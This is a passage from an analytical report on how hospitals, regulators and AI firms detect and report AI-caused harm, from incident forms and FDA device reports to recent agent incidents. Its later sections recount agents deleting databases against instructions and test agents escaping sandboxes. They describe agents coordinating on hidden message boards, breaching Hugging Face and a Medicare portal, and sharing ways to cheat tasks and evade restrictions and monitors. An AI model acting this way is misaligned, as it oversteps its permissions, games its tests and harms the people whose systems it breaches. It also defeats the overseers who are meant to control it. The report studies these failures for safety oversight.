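The chat tools may have harmed nobody, because doctors catch some errors and many others make no difference to the patient. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes research on a language model that advised staff in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations entered the final record. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and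 researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. A reporting system that accepted only cases of harm might have received almost no reports from those clinics, although harmful advice had entered the record in about one visit in 22.

Patients may also have been harmed without any report mentioning AI. Under the assumptions used for Eastmere, each harmed patient has a 7.5% chance of leading to a report that names the tool (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5). The chance of no such report would be 46% after 10 harmed patients and about 5% after 38. VA's form had no place for AI, and the safety center had not yet begun teaching staff to report it, so 7.5% is probably too high. If the figure were 1%, the chance of no such report would not fall to 5% until about 300 patients had been harmed.

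The inspectors' search could also have missed relevant reports. Someone who wrote only that "the note had the wrong dose" may have been describing an AI error without knowing it.

Even if the tools were safe, one would expect so many reports to include at least a few complaints about AI, some of them mistaken. Pennsylvania's state database, which Patient Safety Learning says received more than 300,000 reports in 2024, does contain events involving AI, and *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) made a first attempt to analyze them. The absence of any mention of AI in VA's reports is therefore better evidence of a gap in reporting than of safe tools.

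For the same reason, a rise in reports can be good news. When Pennsylvania's total rose 9.5% in a year, the head of the state's Patient Safety Authority welcomed it, because people tend to report more where the culture supports safety. VA should expect its count of AI incidents to rise once the new category exists, whether or not the tools have gotten worse. To learn anything about the tools from the count, it would also need to know how often staff use them.

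### A place for AI on the form

The simplest remedy is to ask staff to mention AI. Patient Safety Authority (2025) asks facilities in Pennsylvania to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the event description, along with the name of the software. This requires no change to the form, and an analyst can search for the words later. The search will miss reports that give only a product name, and it may return unrelated ones because "AI" is also a medical abbreviation for aortic insufficiency, a heart valve problem.

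AI-related incidents are easier to count if the form has a category for them. VA's safety center had asked for an entry in the list of causes, but a person who sees a cause there that seems more obvious, such as "medication error", has no reason to read further. A separate question, such as "Did any software help to write, calculate or recommend something in this case?", would avoid this problem. It should allow "don't know" as an answer, because a nurse often can't tell how a letter was written.

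Sebin and Karaman Sebin would have reports include much more: the product and its version, the input, the output, what the user did with it, how severe the event was, whether it had happened before and, where possible, how many times people had used the tool. An investigator would want all of this, but few nurses could supply it at the end of a shift, and a long form may put them off reporting at all. It would make sense for staff to name the tool and for the safety office to fill in the version and number of uses from the inventory and logs.

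If a better form raised the chance that a report names the program from 50% to 90%, the chance of discovering Eastmere's fault after 20 patients were harmed would rise from about 9% to about 20%. The form would not help people who never suspect the program. In an example from the Patient Safety Authority, a clinician follows a wrong recommendation from decision-support software, and nobody identifies the mistake until much later.

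### Tagging text that AI wrote

A tag is a marker in the patient's record that identifies text as written by an AI tool, ideally with the product, version and time. An investigator who opened the letter about the patient with the clot would see at once that the program had drafted it, and might begin to suspect the program if they hadn't already. If the vendor later admitted a fault in one version, Eastmere could retrieve every letter that version drafted.

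Tags also make it possible to compare rates. Suppose Eastmere sends 10,000 discharge letters a month, of which the program drafts 3,000. One month, staff report 12 letters with a wrong drug dose. That may be a normal number, but the tags let the safety office see that 8 of the 12 were AI drafts. If the program's letters were no worse than the others, the expected number would be about 4, and the chance of 8 or more would be slightly under 1%. This is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the program is at fault, because doctors may use it for patients with longer medication lists.

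Tagging is easier when an AI scribe writes directly into the record, because the scribe can add the tag itself. When a doctor copies text from a general chat tool and pastes it into the record, the record system can't distinguish it from typed text. The organization could ask doctors to tick a box, which they will sometimes forget, or it could match the chat tool's logs with notes that the same user saved a few minutes later. Neither method would find text from a chatbot on a private phone.

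Editing also complicates tagging. A doctor may keep one sentence of a draft and rewrite the rest, and a colleague may copy that sentence into another note the following week. A tag on the whole first note would overstate the AI's part in it, and the second note might have no tag. The log of AI use that Noori and colleagues proposed would help if it kept the original output, because an investigator could compare the draft with the final text.

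A better form, combined with tags that raised the fourth step from 50% to 90%, would bring the chance of discovering Eastmere's fault to about 36%. Sending all the reports to one office with a 90% chance of connecting them would raise it further, to about 65%. The inputs are invented, but the results show why fixing only one step may be disappointing.

The case for tagging still rests mainly on reasoning. VA OIG argues convincingly that VA can't readily detect patterns or investigate events without tags, but the inspectors had no hospital with tags to compare VA with. More generally, Sebin and Karaman Sebin find limited evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients, and describe their own proposals as safeguards that need testing. An organization like Eastmere could run such a test fairly cheaply by introducing tags and the new form in ten of its twenty departments first and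 comparing how many AI errors each group finds.

### Confidential reporting to an outside organization

There is also a case for combining reports from many hospitals, because a hospital that sees one odd case may never see a second. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals treat unsafe advice from an AI tool, or a marked decline in its performance after an update, like any other patient safety event. Hospitals should record the event in their internal system and, where appropriate, send a version without identifying details to an independent organization. Reports to the device regulator are a separate channel.

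The guidance calls this "voluntary, blinded reporting". The independent organization could be an existing patient safety organization, which collects confidential reports from hospitals under federal law. CHAI was also planning its own registry. The Joint Commission and CHAI argue that confidentiality lets hospitals learn from each other without exposing patients or themselves, and that voluntary reporting avoids new regulation that might hold back innovation.

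It isn't clear how many hospitals would take part. In the HHS OIG study, hospitals didn't have to report 79 of the 94 captured events outside the hospital, and they voluntarily reported 7 of those 79. But HHS OIG could not count reports to patient safety organizations, the channel that the guidance recommends, because the law protects that information. Confidentiality may well encourage hospitals to report, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether they do.

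A blinded report also needs to include the product and version to be of much use to other hospitals, but naming a tool that only one hospital uses could identify that hospital. Eastmere's billing model would be an example, although no other hospital needs a warning about it.

In 2026 the Joint Commission followed its guidance with a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026). The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the certification covers five areas, including governance and safety monitoring. Confidential reporting, one of seven elements in the original guidance, is not one of the five areas, though it may come under monitoring.

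An outside organization can work only with what hospitals send it. If twenty hospitals each file a missing blood thinner as a medication error, without naming the program that wrote the letter, the combined reports will list twenty medication errors with nothing to connect them to the program.

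## Reports to manufacturers and regulators

A US hospital can choose whether to tell a patient safety organization about a faulty program, but federal law requires it to report some kinds of harm from medical devices. These reports go to the manufacturer, which can fix the fault for all its customers, and in some cases to the FDA, which can warn every hospital in the country.

### Who must report what

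The rules cover manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics but not doctors' offices. GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017) sets out their duties:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
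| Hospital or other facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or malfunction | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if it requires remedial action |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |

The organization must report once it has information suggesting that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, including through a user's mistake. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

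Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. Suppose Eastmere's radiology program sends an urgent scan to the bottom of the queue, and a radiologist happens to open it in time. Eastmere would have no duty to tell anyone, although its staff could send the FDA a voluntary report.

The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. The agency reviews 90% of death reports within five days, according to Ong's *FDA*, a written interview with the agency in The Cancer Letter.

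A regulator can see patterns that no single hospital can. Suppose a device injures one patient in 10,000, and 200 hospitals each use it 500 times a year. One hospital would see an injury about every 20 years, but all 200 together would see ten a year. The FDA could notice the problem within months if it heard about all ten, but if it heard about only one in ten, it would get one report a year and be little better able to notice the problem than the hospitals.

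### The duodenoscope outbreaks

A duodenoscope is a long, flexible instrument that doctors put down a patient's throat. Hospitals clean and reuse these scopes, but in the early 2010s contaminated ones spread antibiotic-resistant bacteria between patients. The outbreaks tested device reporting well before AI became common in hospitals.

Senate investigators found that patients fell ill in at least 16 American hospitals, none of which appeared to have properly filed the required report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016).

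Some hospitals probably never suspected that the scopes had caused infections. The American Society for Microbiology explained in a letter, quoted in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016), that until recently doctors had attributed most such infections to the patient's own bacteria and investigated no further. The Senate investigators thought other hospitals had probably missed infections, because those that reported them were mainly large research hospitals with expertise in resistant bacteria.

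At Huntington Memorial Hospital in California, a patient died after a duodenoscope procedure, and tests indicated that the patient's infection was probably related to 14 others. The hospital didn't report the death to the FDA or the manufacturer, according to an FDA inspector quoted in KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*. The Senate investigators also blamed mistakes by device makers. They found a "disconcerting lack of awareness" that the reporting duties existed among the hospital staff, health departments and manufacturers they spoke to.

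The FDA took 17 months to issue a public warning after learning of the problem. It warned hospitals on February 19, 2015, after the Los Angeles Times had described an outbreak at a UCLA hospital that infected seven patients, three of whom died. By then, scopes had infected at least 195 patients across the United States. That count begins in 2012, before the FDA knew of the problem, so a prompt warning could have prevented only some of the infections.

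Even after the outbreaks became public, the FDA could only estimate how many patients the scopes had harmed. For the period from January 2010 to October 2015, it had 319 reports describing up to 404 infections and 44 further exposures, in the United States and abroad. Because several reports could describe the same patient, it estimated that they covered 300 to 350 different patients. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform pointed out that the true number may be higher. Some reports gave only a minimum number of patients, and 17 described a contaminated scope without mentioning the patient it had been used on.

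### Inspections at 17 hospitals

In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals where it had learned of possible harm from duodenoscopes or power morcellators but could find no matching reports.

Surgeons used power morcellators to cut fibroids, which are benign growths in the uterus, into pieces small enough to remove through a small incision. If a supposed fibroid was actually a cancer, the device could spread it. The FDA cleared the first morcellator for fibroids in 1995 and first heard of such a case in November 2013, more than 18 years later. It then estimated that about one in 350 women having fibroid surgery had one type of unsuspected cancer. A surgeon who did 50 of these operations a year would have seen such a patient about every seven years, and could easily have attributed the outcome to the cancer itself.

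Ong reports that the FDA cited 15 of the 17 hospitals for objectionable conditions. Some had not developed or followed written procedures for reporting device problems. Six of the 17 belonged to a network of hospitals that had agreed to report to the FDA, and at least four of those six must have been cited.

Twelve hospitals had failed to report deaths or serious injuries promptly. Massachusetts General Hospital, for example, reported one death 10 months late and another 18 months late. Some hospitals disputed the findings. Advocate Lutheran General Hospital in Illinois said its records showed that the bacteria had not caused any of the ten deaths. UCLA told KFF Health News that it had reported its cases promptly but that the FDA wanted duplicates in a separate system.

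These hospitals aren't a representative sample of US hospitals, because the FDA picked them for their missing reports. However, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, wrote that they "are not unique", which the agency based on how few reports it received relative to the number of hospitals. A research protocol, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, gives three reasons for such gaps: staff don't connect the harm with a device, don't know how to report it or work where people rarely report.

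The FDA decided to take no further action, even though it considered some hospitals' responses inadequate. It told Ong that hospitals had said they were willing to address the violations, and that staff may not realize at once that a device contributed to a death, which can occur years after treatment. The FDA can enforce the rules against hospitals but has generally concentrated on manufacturers, according to GAO. Manufacturers often depend on hospitals to tell them about harm, which weakens the case for this focus.

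### What MAUDE holds on AI

Babic and colleagues looked for MAUDE reports on AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Their dataset covers 823 devices and 943 reports. They say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this seems too high, because the four most-reported product types in their own breakdown account for only 82%. Still, just two devices, a system that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of the reports.

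MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. A product may have many reports because it has many users or an unusually conscientious manufacturer.

The location of the event is also missing from all 943 reports, though it is missing from 90% of reports on medical devices in general. The date of the event is missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% for all devices, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. Without the location, an analyst can't check for a common AI failure, in which a tool does worse in one kind of setting than another.

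The reports' classifications can also be misleading. Two of the 943 reports are classified as deaths, but according to the text of both, the death was unrelated to the device. In another case, software for analyzing blood flow in the heart appeared to have missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer filed the event as an injury, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

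Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports and judged that 25.2% were possibly related to AI. Another 34.5% contained too little information to tell.

How people use a device can matter more than its algorithm. Babic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 266 events reported from 2015 to 2021. Only 18 involved mistakes by users, but 10 of those harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 that involved problems with the devices themselves. The difference in harm rates is probably exaggerated, because users have little reason to report harmless mistakes.

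### Reports about AI in surgery

In 2021 Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. At least ten people were injured, and most of the injury reports allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

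Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link to the AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits.

The rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25 is a good reason to investigate, but it can't settle the dispute. Surgeons may have performed many more operations with TruDi after 2021, and publicity or lawsuits may have prompted more reports. To compare the two periods fairly, investigators would need the number of operations in each. They would also need a record of what the screen showed during each injury and whether the AI features were on.

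Manufacturers and reporters often disagree about what a report means. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI, had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that some of the other incidents came from data display problems. It declined to explain each incident fully. Another report said that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, mislabeled parts of the fetus. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report "does not indicate any safety issue". Outsiders can't easily check either company's account.

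Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, which had 1,357 entries. Of these reports, 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may describe a cracked casing, a dead battery, or an AI error that the reporter did not recognize.

The FDA may also have become less able to interpret such reports. In early 2025, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its units left or were laid off, according to current and former staff. They mainly assessed new devices, but they also checked whether an algorithm's performance declined over time. A government spokesperson said that the agency was still applying the same rigorous standards and still recruiting.

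### Recalls of AI devices

In a recall, a manufacturer removes a product from the market or corrects it, for example with a software update. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recalls, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which Reuters reports is about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

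Early recalls could mean that manufacturers find faults quickly, or that they sell products before testing them properly. The FDA clears most AI devices because they resemble a product already on the market, and this route generally doesn't require a trial on patients.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the second explanation in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Among 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents didn't show whether one existed.

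The difference is much smaller after adjusting for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information was missing. The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 12.7% for devices with a study) because the data included only 43 recalled devices. The statistical method also shrinks weak effects, so the true difference could be bigger than estimated. The results are consistent with clinical testing preventing recalls, but they are far from proving it.

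Ren and colleagues also conclude that problems with how people use a device most often triggered recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported problem of this kind, compared with 31 of the other 872. But the data show only that someone had reported such a problem, and the report could have come after the recall or been unrelated to it.

For 22 of the 43 recalled devices in the study, the researchers found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice from any of the 18 European countries they searched. They matched records by device and company name, so they may have missed some. If they missed none, about half of the recalls began with something other than a public report, such as a complaint to the manufacturer or the manufacturer's own tests.

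### A broken part and a shifted error rate

The FDA's reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. If an implant breaks, an engineer can examine it and find the crack, so one well-described case may be enough to show a defect.

Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can call this a malfunction, because the program also gave a 20% chance of no disease. But if the program gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. About 80 should have had it, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than eight.

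Reports on individual patients, even taken together, don't provide this kind of evidence. The sepsis score used to miss 10 of every 100 septic patients and now misses 20. The fault accounts for about ten of those 20 misses, but nobody can tell which ten. If Eastmere reports none of them, the manufacturer learns nothing. Even if it reports all 20, the manufacturer still needs the number of septic patients, since 20 misses would be normal among 200.

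In the duodenoscope outbreaks, it was similarly difficult to attribute infections to the scopes, because patients also get infections without them. But laboratory tests could link one patient's bacteria to another's. A missed case of sepsis leaves no comparable evidence that the software was involved.

Individual reports work better for AI faults that are obvious from one case. MAUDE contains only two reports on a system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, and both describe emergency alerts that never reached the people they were meant for. A reader can see that this is dangerous without statistics, and the same is true of an ultrasound program that labels a foot as a hand.

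### Tools that are not medical devices

In US law, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't meet this definition, even when a doctor asks it for a diagnosis. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also excludes some software that advises doctors, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. Hospitals that build prediction models for their own patients generally don't submit the models to the FDA.

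At Eastmere, the rules would therefore cover the radiology program but not the billing model or the chatbot on a doctor's phone. They might or might not cover the sepsis score, since the FDA had never reviewed the widely used Epic model. A department that has learned to report device problems to the manufacturer may not know which of its AI tools the rules apply to. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its user can complain to the company, but the complaint is unlikely to appear in MAUDE, where other hospitals could see it.

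The exclusions keep medical device rules from applying to every chatbot that a doctor might consult. Otherwise, makers would need clearance for uses they never planned, and hospitals might have to file reports on ordinary office software. But a wrong dose in a discharge letter is equally dangerous to the patient whether or not the program that wrote it is legally a medical device.

### Proposals for better reporting

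Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant updates to a model's training data and substantial changes in how or where people use it. Manufacturers would also test whether the model gives similar results for similar patients. These reports and tests would provide information about whole groups of patients, which reports of individual events lack.

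Manufacturers may not know what has changed. If an Eastmere ward redesigns its admission form, the vendor of the sepsis score will probably hear about it only if the ward complains. Babic and colleagues accept that patients can change without the manufacturer's knowledge, and that "substantial" is vague. They suggest that manufacturers report too much rather than too little, which would add to everyone's paperwork and could make the important changes harder to spot. A manufacturer would also need outcome labels from its customers to measure accuracy. A fault that began just after one report could go unreported until the next one, three months later.

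Another option is a label like the one on packaged food. It would describe the patients the developers had trained and tested the tool on, so that a hospital with very different patients would know to test it first. The label wouldn't show whether the tool had drifted since the hospital bought it, but it could include a warning that this may happen. Babic and colleagues also want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. That would prevent mistakes such as the two unrelated deaths, but a thorough investigation would be hard to finish within ten working days. It might be better to file a provisional report on time and correct it later.

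KFF Health News reported after the hospital inspections that lawmakers and the FDA had also considered ways to rely less on staff. Health record software could file reports automatically, or analysts could search insurance claims for signs of harm. Both ideas would help when staff forget to report or don't know the rules. But an insurance claim for a blood clot won't show which program wrote the patient's discharge letter, and neither will the health record unless someone has tagged the text.

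Ren and colleagues favor combining databases from different countries. Manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both MAUDE and the European notices, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. However, manufacturers issue the European notices to announce corrective action, so some may describe a fault the manufacturer was already fixing. A combined database would help warn hospitals in other countries, but might not reveal many faults that nobody knew about.

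More modestly, manufacturers could report the number of uses, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose for incident reports. Vendors of online software can often count uses automatically, and the count would help the FDA judge whether a rise like TruDi's reflected more failures or just more operations.

### Duties on organizations that use AI in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on both the companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems (providers) and the organizations that use them (deployers). High-risk systems include AI in many medical devices and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The law therefore covers banks and employers, which US device reporting does not.

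Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to give the provider information about its performance. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

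These duties do not apply yet. The law originally set them to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments in 2026 moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the existing medical device rules still apply in European hospitals, and providers of AI in those devices will continue to report injuries mainly under those rules.

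The duty to monitor could help reveal a change in the error rate, which American hospitals have no general duty to look for. How much it helps will depend on the provider's instructions. If they require Eastmere to compare predictions with outcomes every month, someone has to collect the outcomes. But a hospital could follow instructions that only require staff to watch for unusual results and still miss a doubled error rate.

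Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a small department that needs ten months of cases to detect a doubling.

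## When the tool is an agent that takes actions

A doctor reads the sepsis score and signs the discharge letter, so a person has at least a chance to stop a mistake. An AI agent can book, send or delete things without anyone checking first.

Suppose Eastmere's surgical department sets up an agent to cancel duplicate appointments. The cardiology clinic books many patients twice on purpose, once for a heart scan and once to see the doctor. All departments share one booking system, and on a Friday night the agent also works through cardiology's calendar, canceling 900 appointments in 15 minutes.

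The surgical department sees a tidy calendar and has no reason to complain. Cardiology notices on Monday, when patients don't turn up, but its staff have never heard of the agent. The only evidence is a list of cancellations in the booking system's log, not an odd score or badly written letter that someone could look at. The log records the cancellations under the name of the secretary whose account the agent uses.

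### Failures that people notice at once

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. The outage lasted about 30 hours. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out Replit's coding agent, discovered that it had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes.

Both failures were obvious almost immediately, but that did little good because nobody can read an alert and respond to it within nine seconds. A backup that the agent can't change or delete would help, as would a one-day delay before deletions take effect.

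For slower damage, the harm is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the time until someone stops it. In Eastmere's case, a speed limit would do more good than fast detection. The booking agent would have canceled 1,800 appointments if staff had stopped it after half an hour, but only 60 if the booking system had allowed 20 cancellations an hour and nobody had noticed for three hours.

The PocketOS and Replit cases provide little evidence about team-by-team adoption, because both were small operations in which the people using the agent also depended on the data it destroyed. They knew what had happened and which tool had done it. In a large organization, the team that knows what happened may not know which tool did it.

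### One team's agent in another team's systems

gentic.news, a site that aggregates AI news, summarizes two cases at large companies. At Meta, an employee used an internal agent to analyze a question on a company forum, and the agent posted advice there without approval. This led to a security incident that exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees for nearly two hours. At Amazon, an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and the summary links this to several severe outages of the retail website.

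In the Amazon case, the engineer made the change, so it is closer to a doctor following a bad recommendation than to an agent acting alone. Outages also tend to have several causes, so the agent's part may be smaller than the summary suggests. Aggregators and security vendors pick dramatic incidents, so their collections help in finding cases but can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. It involved research models that OpenAI was training and testing in May and June 2026 and did not intend to release. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many were supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate with each other, but they could use an internal service to install software. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents on that service,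 which gradually became a message board. By May 26, an agent had reached the internet.

An internal team saw some of this in late May. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The tests then resumed. By July 8, agents had internet access again and had started a new board.

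At Eastmere, the laboratory knew about its new code but not about the sepsis score that depended on it. OpenAI had a similar gap, even though it probably knows as much about AI agents as any company. One team had seen the strange behavior, and another had to fix an outage. The outage was obvious, but fixing it did not fix the underlying problem.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Between July 10 and July 12, agents from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were searching for the answers to the test, which required them to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

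OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement on the breach that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity by the time the two companies got in touch. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and attributed it to an AI agent system, but did not know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a weekend of automated activity. Hugging Face used AI models for the reconstruction; one person would need about 47 hours just to read the events at ten seconds each.

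OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity inside the company on July 19, about a week after the break-in. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own networks. Staff connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, and OpenAI made its involvement public the next day. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out that they were its own.

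OpenAI already had monitors to catch this kind of behavior. They read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach, so they could not detect the behavior there.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. But the signs were not subtle. For example, one agent's reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

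The agents also used four accounts on four other services. One of the services was Modal, a cloud computing company, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services, who may then have to pass the warning on to the customers whose accounts the agents used.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team. A break-in at an Australian government website three weeks earlier took far longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

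OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. On June 19, after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient-level records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

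| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | July 10–12 | June 19 |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by July 16 | OpenAI, by August 12 |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the affected organization | By July 21 | September 10 |
| The public hears of the break-in | July 16 | September 23 |

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, began checking the claim on Monday, and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email.

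Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that disclosing the breach through a general government inbox was unacceptable. A direct call might have saved a day and a half, and perhaps more if it had gone to someone senior. But the longest delays came earlier, when OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the break-in and another 29 to send the email. US hospitals have ten working days to report a death involving a medical device. Under the same deadline, counted from August 12, OpenAI's email would have been due on August 26.

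OpenAI may have had reasons to wait. Its security team found the break-in during a review of billions of agent runs, and a mistaken warning would have wasted the agency's time. Still, an early message asking for a named contact would have taken little effort, and the agency could have looked for damage while OpenAI finished its checks.

### What the logs contained

OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, working backward month by month. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reports that the review uses roughly 7,000 AI chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. After a broad search, AI models narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators examine what remains. At that rate, running the review for a month costs over $15 million, which few organizations could pay, although few have nearly as many logs.

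By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations, including four Australian government bodies. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) also gives the figure of more than 100. A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system. OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, but it expected to send more notices, some about events from months earlier.

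Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, count more than 15 incidents that had become public by late September. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, had uncovered many of them, and the company had missed several for months. For example, the research nonprofit Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a civil rights website of the US Department of Education.

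Researchers could do this because the agents had left traces in public places. The largest known collection was on a mostly defunct German wiki, where agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Fortune (2026) describes close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded tens of thousands of agent visits to a single news address. The statistics page also showed part of what the agents were working on and somebody's access key.

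Volunteers were among the first people to see the agents' activity. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the wiki's moderators were already deleting the agents' pages in June, weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. They may have taken the pages for ordinary spam, and they dealt with the immediate problem, like the nurse who dismisses a bad alert. Even a suspicious moderator would have had trouble working out which company to contact.

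Public cases tend to exaggerate how many failures outsiders catch, and OpenAI's review offers a partial check on this. One person briefed on the review told Seetharaman and colleagues that by mid-September the company had found roughly two dozen incidents, and the number kept rising. The logs probably held more cases than outsiders had found, but the comparison is rough because one incident can affect several organizations and nobody has published a full list. The evidence was already in OpenAI's logs, but the company began a thorough search only after a breach at another company.

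Anthropic, Google and Meta said they had found similar behavior by their own agents after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to look. OpenAI has the longest public record of such incidents, but that doesn't show its agents behave worse than other companies', because the number of known cases depends heavily on how hard someone has searched.

### Deciding whom to tell

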